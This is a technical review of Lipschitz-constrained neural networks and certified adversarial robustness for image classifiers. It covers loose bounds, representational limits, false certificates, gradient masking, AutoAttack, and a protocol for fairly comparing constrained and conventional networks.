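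This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, robust accuracy combines stability with clean accuracy, and the networks with small τ start from a much lower clean accuracy. At radius 0.42, the network with τ = 0.25 retains 86% of its clean accuracy under attack, against 62% for the network with τ = 8. Its predictions are more stable, as its certificates suggest, but fewer of them are correct. Second, PGD gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Béthune and colleagues ran it as a check on the certificates. The true worst-case accuracy for τ = 8 lies between 2.0% and 38.8%, and a stronger attack might reverse the ranking.

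Brau and colleagues describe robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Heavy data augmentation can make a network hard to fool without making its robustness provable. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

### Loose bounds

A correct value of L can also overstate how fast the scores change near a particular image. The earlier two-input example network has a product bound of 3. The ReLU sets the first number to zero at the input (−1, 1) and at every input within a distance of 1. Only the second score, which is 1.5 times the second number, can change in that region, so the local Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The margin at (−1, 1) is also 1.5. The product bound certifies a radius of 0.35 and the local constant certifies 0.71, while the nearest tie between the two scores is at a distance of 1.

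*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) turns this reasoning into an algorithm for deeper networks. Given a user-chosen ball around an input, the algorithm calculates the range of values that each first-layer neuron can receive. If the range is entirely positive, a ReLU has slope 1 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. Only neurons whose range includes zero keep an uncertain slope between 0 and 1. The algorithm uses these narrower slopes to bound the sensitivity of the next layer, then repeats the process through to the output. It solves a small matrix optimisation problem at each layer instead of one large problem for the whole network, so the computation grows linearly with depth.

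Xu and Sivaranjani proved that their estimate is a true upper bound on the local constant, and they call the ordinary product bound "highly conservative". When the ball is small enough, their estimate approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest value a valid bound could have. They also compared a conventionally trained network with one trained for robustness, and found that the local estimates closely matched the networks' robustness. However, one of their main comparisons used randomly generated networks with only five inputs and two outputs, which are far smaller than an image classifier.

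A local constant is valid only inside the ball it was computed for, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by √2 times the local constant. A larger ball tends to raise the constant because more neurons can switch on or off inside it. The user has to balance the ball's size against the constant and repeat the calculation for every image, whereas a global bound needs no extra computation once the network is trained.

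Defenders of global bounds can reply that a loose bound never makes a fragile prediction look safe. In networks with orthogonal layers, the product bound is also much closer to the true constant, because each layer preserves lengths. The certificate can still understate the distance to the decision boundary, because the scores may change more slowly around a given image than the true constant allows. According to Brau and colleagues, the certificate equals the actual distance for classifiers whose score is itself that distance, like the function in Béthune and colleagues' proof.

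Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measured the gap in a harder setting, where the model assigns a class to every pixel and one perturbation can change thousands of predictions. Each pixel has its own margin and certified radius. If the 100 least secure pixels each have a radius of 0.01, changing all of them takes a perturbation of length at least √(100 × 0.01²), or 0.1, because the squared radii add up. Massena and colleagues sort the correctly classified pixels from the smallest radius upwards and add the squared radii until the total reaches ε². The number of pixels included is the most that a perturbation of length ε could cause to be misclassified.

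This calculation assumes that a single perturbation can produce the worst possible change at all those pixels at once, but often none can. To measure the effect, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 photographs of cats and dogs with three methods and kept the most damaging result for each. Accuracy under attack was higher than the certificates guaranteed, and the difference appeared to grow with ε.

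They give three reasons: certificates at larger ε require networks trained to trade more accuracy for robustness, the worst changes to the scores become harder to achieve as ε increases, and the attacks may miss the worst perturbation. If the attacks do miss it, the networks are less robust than they look, so loose certificates may not explain the whole gap. Still, certified accuracy alone probably could not have predicted the accuracy that Massena and colleagues measured.

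The strength of a guarantee also depends on the metric. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, their network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1. For the class "person", they certified the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of the regions' combined area. This overlap was 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed minimum at the same ε was 3.8%. People occupy few pixels, so a worst-case attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on them.

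### What norm-constrained layers can represent

Another objection is that limiting each layer's norm restricts what a network can compute more than limiting L does. Huster and colleagues argued in 2018, as quoted by Béthune and colleagues, that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from solving harder problems. Their best-known example is the absolute value function, |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network usually computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2. The second adds the two results, which can stretch lengths by √2 again, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 makes the network compute |x|/2 instead.

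No other arrangement of ordinary norm-constrained ReLU layers computes |x| exactly. The output can have a slope of 1 only if every layer passes on the full change in its input, and a ReLU that switches off discards part of that change. Béthune and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues with the general result that a ReLU network whose layers all preserve gradient length must be affine (linear plus a constant).

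This is compatible with the claim that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent every boundary. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether |x| is greater than 1. The constrained ReLU network can use the score |x|/2 − 1/2, which changes sign at exactly the right places. At x = 3, the boundary is at a distance of 2, but the score is 1, so the certificate covers only half of that distance. Huster and colleagues' example is therefore an objection to the certificates that such networks can give, more than to the decisions they can make.

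For L∞ perturbations the loss can be far greater than half. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied inputs made of d zeros and ones, with a label that depends only on the number of ones. Any two different inputs are at an L∞ distance of 1, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz function can certify all of them at a radius of 1/2. They proved that for every non-constant rule of this kind, there is a dataset on which no network made of norm-bounded layers and activations applied to one number at a time can certify a radius above 1/(2d). With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that limit is about 0.0006. The theorem covers every such activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so replacing ReLU with another one does not help.

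GroupSort avoids the problem because it compares several numbers at once. In its simplest version, it sorts a pair of numbers in ascending order. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, which GroupSort orders as −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the first from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have a norm of 1 and sorting preserves length, so the output keeps the full magnitude of x.

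Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks under suitable norm constraints can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely. Béthune and colleagues point out that practical versions use orthogonal matrices, for which nobody had proved a corresponding theorem, although they had not encountered a function that these networks failed to approximate. Zhang and colleagues found that in the L∞ setting, GroupSort networks that sort values in pairs need a depth that grows in proportion to d for some functions of d binary inputs.

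Residual connections offer a way to keep ReLU. A block that returns x − 2 · ReLU(x) computes −|x|, and the next layer can reverse the sign. The usual rule for residual blocks bounds this block's Lipschitz constant by 1 + 2 = 3, but its slope is always 1 or −1, so its true constant is 1. Similarly, for vectors, the block x − h · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz whenever h lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖₂², because its Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Most residual designs reduce the slope more. For instance, averaging the input with the output of another 1-Lipschitz layer reduces it wherever the two do not change in the same direction.

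These constructions answer the objection in theory, but constrained networks can still be less accurate in practice. Massena and colleagues built the same segmentation architecture from ordinary layers and from 1-Lipschitz layers, and trained the Lipschitz version for accuracy. On Cityscapes it classified 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the ordinary version. The average overlap score across classes, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, was 51.8 against 64.6. It is unclear whether these gaps reflect a limit on what the layers can represent or the difficulty of training them. The accurate Lipschitz network was also too brittle to give meaningful certificates at useful values of ε, so Massena and colleagues used a smaller τ in their other experiments.

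### False certificates

The margin theorem applies only if L is a true upper bound, so a certificate guarantees nothing if the program that issues it uses too small a value of L. The false certificates that GloRo issued for MNIST images came from flaws in its code and do not contradict the theorem.

Rescaling a network's weights can make a certifier report false radii even when it changes no decisions. Suppose someone multiplies the weights and constants of the last layer by 10⁻²³. The common 32-bit number format can still represent the scores, but programs usually compute the layer's norm by squaring numbers of this size. The squares are around 10⁻⁴⁶, below the format's smallest positive number of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so they round to zero. A program without a safeguard then computes a Lipschitz bound of zero and reports an unlimited certified radius for every image.

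Other errors would remain even with perfect arithmetic. For example, stopping power iteration early can leave each layer's norm slightly too large, and this excess compounds with depth. If each layer has a norm of 1.02 instead of 1, the product over 20 layers is 1.49, and a claimed radius of 0.14 is proven only up to 0.094.

Béthune and colleagues had a similar problem with skew orthogonal convolutions, which are layers designed to preserve length. Using power iteration, they measured Lipschitz constants above 1 for these layers. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so a reading clearly above 1 is strong evidence of a violation. They switched to a method that keeps the bound but does not make the convolutions exactly orthogonal. The bound of 1.002 in their random-label experiment exceeds 1 by much less, and dividing the certified radii by 1.002 corrects for it.

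Better software can fix all these faults without changing the theorem. A computer rounds the network's scores as well as the bound, so a careful certifier has to subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin before calculating the radius. The idea itself has different weaknesses. L depends on the scale of the scores, and a valid bound can be far too high around a particular image.

A loose bound can also hide mistakes in the certification code. If the code overstates a certified radius by 50%, but the nearest adversarial input is three times as far away as the correct radius, every attack within the claimed radius will fail. Failed attacks therefore cannot show that the code is sound, although a successful attack inside a certified radius proves that the certificate is false.

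## How to test for robustness that is not tied to one attack

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial input exists within the permitted distance or the attack did not find one. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defender, so it is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that stronger attacks bring this bound closer to the true share. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, but it is usually close to zero for a conventionally trained network. Comparisons of constrained and conventional networks therefore mostly compare upper bounds, and an attack that works badly on one of the networks can reverse the ranking.

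### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks follow the slope of the loss. Gradient masking makes this slope missing, random or misleading, so these attacks can fail even though adversarial inputs still exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause masking. A step that rounds the input has no useful derivative. A network that makes random choices has a different gradient on every run. A defence that chains long computations together can make the gradient vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

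One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD has no useful gradient. Jacob Buckman and colleagues, who designed the encoding, wrote an attack for encoded images and trained a network against it. The network kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack, with an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

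Adversarial images computed on a different network lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything a transfer attacker knows and more, so this result pointed to a fault in the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues fixed that attack by keeping the encoding when computing the network's output and replacing it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy then fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for a network with PGD training and no encoding. The transfer attack had shown that gradients were masked, but it accounted for only 13 of the 50 points by which the original white-box attack had overstated the network's robustness.

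A model with no unusual components can also mask its gradients if its scores are large. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the model is very confident, and in 32-bit arithmetic it becomes exactly zero once the true class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 104, because the other classes' probabilities round to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7%, while a more varied set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

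Lipschitz experiments are especially prone to this error because conventional training makes the scores large, while a small L keeps them small. A cross-entropy attack may therefore be weaker against the conventional network, which would make the constraint's benefit look smaller than it is. Attacks on the constrained network can be weakened in the same way if they use a training loss with a large τ.

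A Lipschitz bound does not rule out other kinds of masking either, because it limits how steep the margin is but not how often the slope changes direction. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin can rise for a distance of 0.01 from an image and then fall all the way to the boundary, so an attacker who follows the gradient at the image moves away from the boundary. The certificate still holds, so masking can inflate a constrained network's robust accuracy but not its certified accuracy.

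### Training on a single attack

FGSM training takes little compute because each image needs only one extra gradient, but a network can lower its loss by curving the loss surface around each image so that a single gradient step fails to find a damaging perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) documented this in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and other colleagues had earlier trained on a one-step attack. That attack resembles FGSM but moves towards the class the model considers least likely. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified, with attacks limited to an L∞ perturbation of 16/256.

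| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One-step, white-box | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One-step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two-step, white-box | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step, white-box | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The defended network looks almost immune to the attack it was trained on, with an error rate only 4.6 points above its clean error. An attacker who cannot see its weights can raise its error by three times as much by transferring perturbations from Inception v4. The most harmful attack in the table uses half of the permitted change for a random step, which moves the image out of the region where the loss surface is sharply curved, and the other half for a gradient step. An attack with two gradient steps is stronger than this randomised attack on the ordinary network but weaker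 on the defended one, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction on the defended network.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that the network had weakened the attack, not just learned to recognise its results. Perturbations computed on the defended network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. The defended network's gradients averaged 0.17 in size, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. Its loss surface was steep around the images and changed direction within a short distance, so flatness cannot explain why the one-step attack failed.

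Training against one attack can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with an L∞ limit of 8/255. It reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Starting FGSM from a random point within the limit, instead of from the original image, raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. Doubling the FGSM step to 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. They named this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. They suspect that FGSM images from a fixed start are too uniform, because each colour value moves by the full limit or not at all, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

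Accuracy under the training attack does not show whether robustness to other attacks has collapsed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an FGSM training run in which accuracy under FGSM rose sharply at about the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. A random start does not reliably prevent this. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports a run of FGSM-RS, which adds a random start, in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped to zero after about 70 passes. Earlier, Tramèr and colleagues used their own randomised attack to train a network on handwritten digits. The network correctly classified more than 90% of images altered by that attack, but only 18% under a 20-step PGD attack.

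Most Lipschitz methods do not train on adversarial examples. A researcher can still fit a network to one attack, such as FGSM, by using accuracy under that attack to choose L, τ or when to stop training. The obvious safeguard is to make these choices with one attack and report results under others.

### When PGD training does not carry over

Training against a strong attack such as PGD largely avoids masking, but the resulting robustness may still be specific to one type of perturbation. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) lists changes that earlier researchers had used against a PGD-trained network for handwritten digits, including adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the image by 20° before the attack, and flipping five random pixels. Under slight extensions of the original L∞ limit, the PGD-trained network did worse than an equivalent undefended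 network.

In their own test on CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen colour values within each image. With 26% of the values swapped, a large PGD-trained network classified 31.7% of images correctly, compared with 15.4% for the same type of network with no defence. A small four-layer network trained with both PGD and weight decay reached 63.1%, although it had 0.4% as many parameters as the large networks and had not been trained on images with swapped values.

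This experiment shows that robustness to one perturbation is a poor guide to robustness to another, but it is weaker evidence for weight decay, because the networks also differed in depth, size and training. When Galloway and colleagues used a gradient to choose which values to change, up to 1% of them, the small network's advantage nearly disappeared. The attack succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on the small network and 28.4% on the large PGD-trained one.

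Under L∞ attacks, the large PGD-trained network did better than the small network up to a perturbation limit of about 40/255, and worse beyond it. This reversal is hard to interpret because the attack took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a colour value no further than 40/255 from its random starting point. At larger limits, the attack could not use the full perturbation allowed. Galloway and colleagues' broader advice is still sound. They recommend testing several attacks that played no part in training, over the full range of perturbation sizes.

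### Signs that an attack has failed

Several quick checks can expose a broken attack, because some results are impossible if the attack finds the worst perturbation. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each of which comes from comparing a stronger attacker with a weaker one.

In transfer experiments, the most useful warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box attack of the same size. The white-box attacker could have used the same perturbation, so the white-box search must have missed it. This gap does not show how much robustness remains. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with middling black-box accuracy as a mixture of masking and real improvement. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fits this description, since it still had 30% accuracy after the masking was gone. A small gap may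 only mean that the white-box attack needs more steps or restarts. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is suspicious for similar reasons.

A second comparison uses very large perturbations. With colour values between 0 and 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The network gives that image a single label, which is correct for only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy must fall to zero. If measured accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing. Measured accuracy should also never rise as the limit increases, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

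As another check, Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the permitted distance of an image. If some of them fool the network and the gradient attack does not, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. This test works only if the noise stays within the same limit as the attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm about eleven times that of an attack of size 0.5, so it may well cause more errors than the attack even if the network does not mask its gradients.

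These signs can prove that an attack is broken, but an attack can also be broken without showing any of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They study defences that add random noise inside the network, and argue that the list does not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they published the list.

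Black-box tests have the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the curvature in the loss surface by training Inception v3 partly on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained could not weaken them. The highest error rate under any of their transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but white-box attacks with a random first step still produced error rates similar to those of the network trained on the one-step attack. Galloway and colleagues cite later query attacks as evidence that the black-box robustness did not hold in general. One of these attacks estimates gradients from the outputs, and another uses a genetic algorithm.

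Good accuracy under random noise is even weaker evidence of adversarial robustness, because a small step in a random direction seldom crosses a decision boundary. Noise tests are still worth running because noise occurs in practice, but their results should be reported separately.

### AutoAttack and Square Attack

Much of the inconsistency between published results comes from attacks that researchers tuned by hand or not at all. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings.

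Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Each run has 100 steps and starts with a step of twice the permitted limit. At set checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far. One version attacks the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, which in its basic form is

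loss = −(true-class score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by ten scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the loss doesn't change. An attack that uses this loss therefore works the same way on a network with L = 1 and on a rescaled copy with L = 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. It needs at least four classes, so it does not apply to two-class problems.

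The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed distance. The fourth, Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), changes a square patch at a random position, queries the target model for its scores and uses them to continue the search, keeping the total perturbation close to the permitted limit. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot disrupt it. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

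AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

Individual results show why a single attack is not enough.

| CIFAR-10 model, by first author | Clean accuracy | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
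|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang (2020) | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Chan (2020) | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Madry (2018), PGD training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

The L∞ limit was 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao's model. Pang's model would look excellent in a study that attacked only the cross-entropy loss, although it has no robustness. On Xiao's model, the black-box Square Attack caused more errors than any of the gradient attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Testing with Square Attack alone can also mislead, since Chan's model kept 71.4% accuracy under it and almost none under the white-box attacks. On Madry's network, the gradient attacks give similar results, but Square Attack alone would overstate robust accuracy by nine points.

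Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues use it to rank models but exclude those with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Ordinary Lipschitz-constrained networks are eligible, but classifiers that use randomized smoothing are not. The RobustBench team also asks outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying a particular defence, and its software flags results that may need an adaptive attack.

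### A protocol for comparing the two kinds of network

A fair comparison must not let a weak attack favour one type of model, or let other differences between the networks be mistaken for an effect of the constraint. The following steps prevent both problems.

1. Train the constrained and conventional networks with the same architecture, data, augmentation and number of passes. If the constrained network uses GroupSort, the conventional one should use it too, with unrestricted weights. Repeat every training run with several random seeds and report the spread.
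2. Train the constrained network at several values of L, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64, and keep τ fixed so that changes in the two cannot cancel out. At least one bound should be loose enough to have little effect on training.
3. Choose all settings on a validation set with one attack, then leave them alone. The final results should come from fresh images and include attacks that had no role in the choice.
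4. Match the clean accuracy of the two networks, or report it beside every robustness figure. Where an exact match is impossible, plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for every L.
5. Run AutoAttack on each network in both L2 and L∞, with limits that increase from zero until accuracy reaches zero. The range should include the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. Compare the result with certified accuracy to catch false certificates.
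6. Compute transfer attacks on surrogates of both kinds and apply them to targets of both kinds, which gives four pairings. Surrogates need different seeds from the targets and preferably separate training images. Use one-step as well as iterative attacks, because Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative perturbations transferred less reliably.
7. Run Square Attack on every target with the same number of queries, and plot accuracy against the number used. A constraint that only slows the search will show up as a gap that closes with more queries.
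8. Add noise that neither network met in training, at several strengths and with repeated draws. Use the same draws for both networks, give the L2 length of the noise, and include at least one other disturbance, such as swapped pixels.

For each target, the final robust accuracy at a given perturbation size should count an image as safe only if every attack in steps 5 to 7 failed on it. Averaging over attacks hides weaknesses. In a 2017 competition that Tramèr and colleagues describe, the winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3% under the submitted attacks, but only 11.8% under some of them. A separate black-box accuracy should combine only the transfer and query attacks.

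The test needs both conventional and constrained surrogates because using only one kind can bias the comparison. A constrained target may resist attacks from conventional surrogates merely because its gradients point in different directions from theirs, and an attacker who trains a constrained surrogate would do better. But attacks from constrained surrogates may be weak against every target. Perturbations from the defended Inception v3 similarly did less harm even to undefended networks.

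The number of test images limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the sampling error at 95% confidence is about ±3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about ±1 point with 10,000. Variation between seeds adds to this error, so a two-point difference between single networks on 1,000 images is weak evidence of a real difference in robustness.

### Robust accuracy and transfer rate

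The transfer rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the surrogate, so it can rise while the target's robust accuracy improves. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, under the assumption that a perturbation that fails on the surrogate never fools the target.

| Invented example | Conventional surrogate and target | Constrained surrogate and target |
|---|---|---|
| Images both models classify correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
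| Attack fools the surrogate | 900 | 500 |
| Attack also fools the target | 450 | 350 |
| Transfer rate | 50% | 70% |
| Target still correct | 550 (55%) | 650 (65%) |

The transfer rate is 50% for the conventional pair and 70% for the constrained pair, but the attacker succeeds on 100 fewer images against the constrained pair. The share of images on which the target fails is the surrogate's failure rate multiplied by the transfer rate, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the conventional pair and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the constrained pair. Because the constrained surrogate fails on only half of the images, its transfer rate would have to reach 90% for the attacker to do as well as against the conventional pair.

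A higher transfer rate between the constrained models may reflect easier images rather than a closer resemblance between the models. The 500 images on which the constrained surrogate fails are probably the ones nearest to a decision boundary, and many of these will be easy to attack on any model. The conventional surrogate's 900 failures include images that are much harder to attack. To separate similarity from difficulty, a researcher can compute transfer rates for both pairs of models using only the images on which the attacks fool both surrogates.

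Robust accuracy on a selected set of images can also be misleading. Suppose the conventional target classifies 95% of all test images correctly and the constrained target 80%, and the proportions in the example hold for all the images each target classifies correctly. Overall robust accuracy is then 52% for both the conventional target (0.95 × 0.55) and the constrained one (0.80 × 0.65). The constrained target loses its ten-point advantage because it misclassifies more images before any attack.

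The example also pairs each target with a surrogate of its own kind, but a real attacker can use whichever surrogate works best. If perturbations from the conventional surrogate fooled the constrained target on 400 of the 1,000 images, the target's robust accuracy would be at most 60%, even though the transfer rate for that pairing would be 44%.

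## Results of black-box attacks on Lipschitz-constrained models

Most published attacks on Lipschitz-constrained networks are white-box, and direct black-box comparisons with conventionally trained networks are rare. The main robustness tests in four studies from 2018 to 2024 include no transfer attack on a network with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound, and they do not compare the accuracy of such a network with that of an undefended one under the same query attack. The closest comparison is a query attack on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, but the conventional classifier in that test had a noise filter in front of it. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from white-box attacks, the best of which does at least as much damage as any black-box attack.

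### Early results with penalties and adversarial training

Parseval networks, introduced by Cisse and colleagues in 2017, are an early Lipschitz-regularised design. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), Qian and Wegman wrote that the robustness claimed for Parseval networks and similar designs often rested on weak attacks or small perturbations, and that none of them had matched adversarial training. Qian and Wegman were presenting a rival design, but their objection is serious.

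*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) combines adversarial training with spectral normalisation. Comparing such a network with a conventional one would mix the effects of the two methods. Comparing adversarial training with and without spectral normalisation is more informative, but it can show only what the Lipschitz constraint adds to a network that already has another defence.

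Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, tested a Lipschitz penalty both with and without adversarial training, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 to minimise

average loss + ε · (average gradient norm) + λ · (largest gradient norm),

where each gradient is that of the loss with respect to the image. They proved that one-step adversarial training with a small perturbation ε has nearly the same effect as the middle term. The last term is the Lipschitz penalty. Nobody can search every possible input for the largest gradient, so their program takes the largest one in each batch of 128 training images. This makes the network less sensitive near the training data but guarantees nothing elsewhere.

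Finlay and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant of 1.32 for a defended ResNeXt-34 (a 34-layer variant of the residual network), compared with 13.70 for the undefended version. These are the largest gradient norms they measured on the test images, so the true constants may be higher. The usual upper bound, the product of the layers' norms, was at least 10¹² for their networks, too large to narrow the range usefully. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn that the largest gradient in a dataset can be far below the true constant. For their own defence, they dropped the Lipschitz penalty and penalised only the average gradient norm.

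The figure of 1.32 also reflects more than the penalty, because Finlay and colleagues trained that network on adversarial examples and added a tanh layer, which limits the range of the scores. Adversarial training alone had already reduced the estimate to 5.22.

Finlay and colleagues attacked every network with seven methods. The six white-box methods were one-step and iterative gradient attacks in both L2 and L∞, DeepFool, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last two look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The seventh was the Boundary attack, which queries the network and uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original. They ran it on only 1,000 test images, for 5,000 iterations, because it needs a lot of computation.

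PGD in the norm used to measure the perturbation was the most effective attack on every network. The main warning sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, therefore did not appear. However, Finlay and colleagues published the defended networks' results only under PGD, so we can't tell from them how much the penalty helped against the Boundary attack. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly, where "penalty" means the version that limits gradients in the L2 norm.

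| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, L2 0.1 | PGD, L2 1.5 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN (9 layers) | conventional | 94.0 | 61.9 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| AllCNN (9 layers) | penalty | 93.7 | 70.7 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-34 | conventional | 94.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-34 | penalty | 94.6 | 72.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNeXt-34 | conventional | 95.9 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNeXt-34 | penalty | 95.7 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
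| ResNeXt-34 | tanh layer | 96.0 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 26.7 |
| ResNeXt-34 | penalty and tanh layer | 95.8 | 80.4 | 21.6 | 27.5 |
| ResNeXt-34 | adversarial training and tanh layer | 96.2 | 87.3 | 12.8 | 37.6 |
| ResNeXt-34 | all three | 95.9 | 87.9 | 21.4 | 36.2 |

At an L2 distance of 0.1, the penalty alone raised accuracy under attack by 9 to 35 points and barely reduced clean accuracy. This perturbation is very small; spread evenly over an image, it changes each colour value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. At a distance of 1.5, the penalty no longer helped any of the three networks, and at an L∞ limit of 8/255 it helped only the smallest.

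The results at larger distances are suspect because they depend on the tanh layer. The slope of tanh approaches zero for large scores, so a confident network passes almost no gradient back to the attacker. PGD can then fail for the same reason it fails on networks with very large scores. An attacker could avoid this problem by computing gradients on the scores before the tanh, but Finlay and colleagues used standard versions of all seven attacks, none designed to get around this layer.

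The penalty also added little to a network that already had the other two defences. Accuracy at 0.1 rose by only 0.6 points, and the median distance at which PGD succeeded fell from 0.61 to 0.56. Accuracy at 1.5 rose from 12.8% to 21.4%, but masking is the most likely explanation for that gain.

A later example shows that a single attack can overstate a gain in robustness more than tenfold. In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues set small internal values to zero in networks that had already been adversarially trained. They argue that this lowers the Lipschitz constant on observed data, although a function that jumps from zero to a threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant. At the strongest setting, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.9% under an L∞ Carlini–Wagner attack, but only from 60.0% to 62.0% under AutoAttack.

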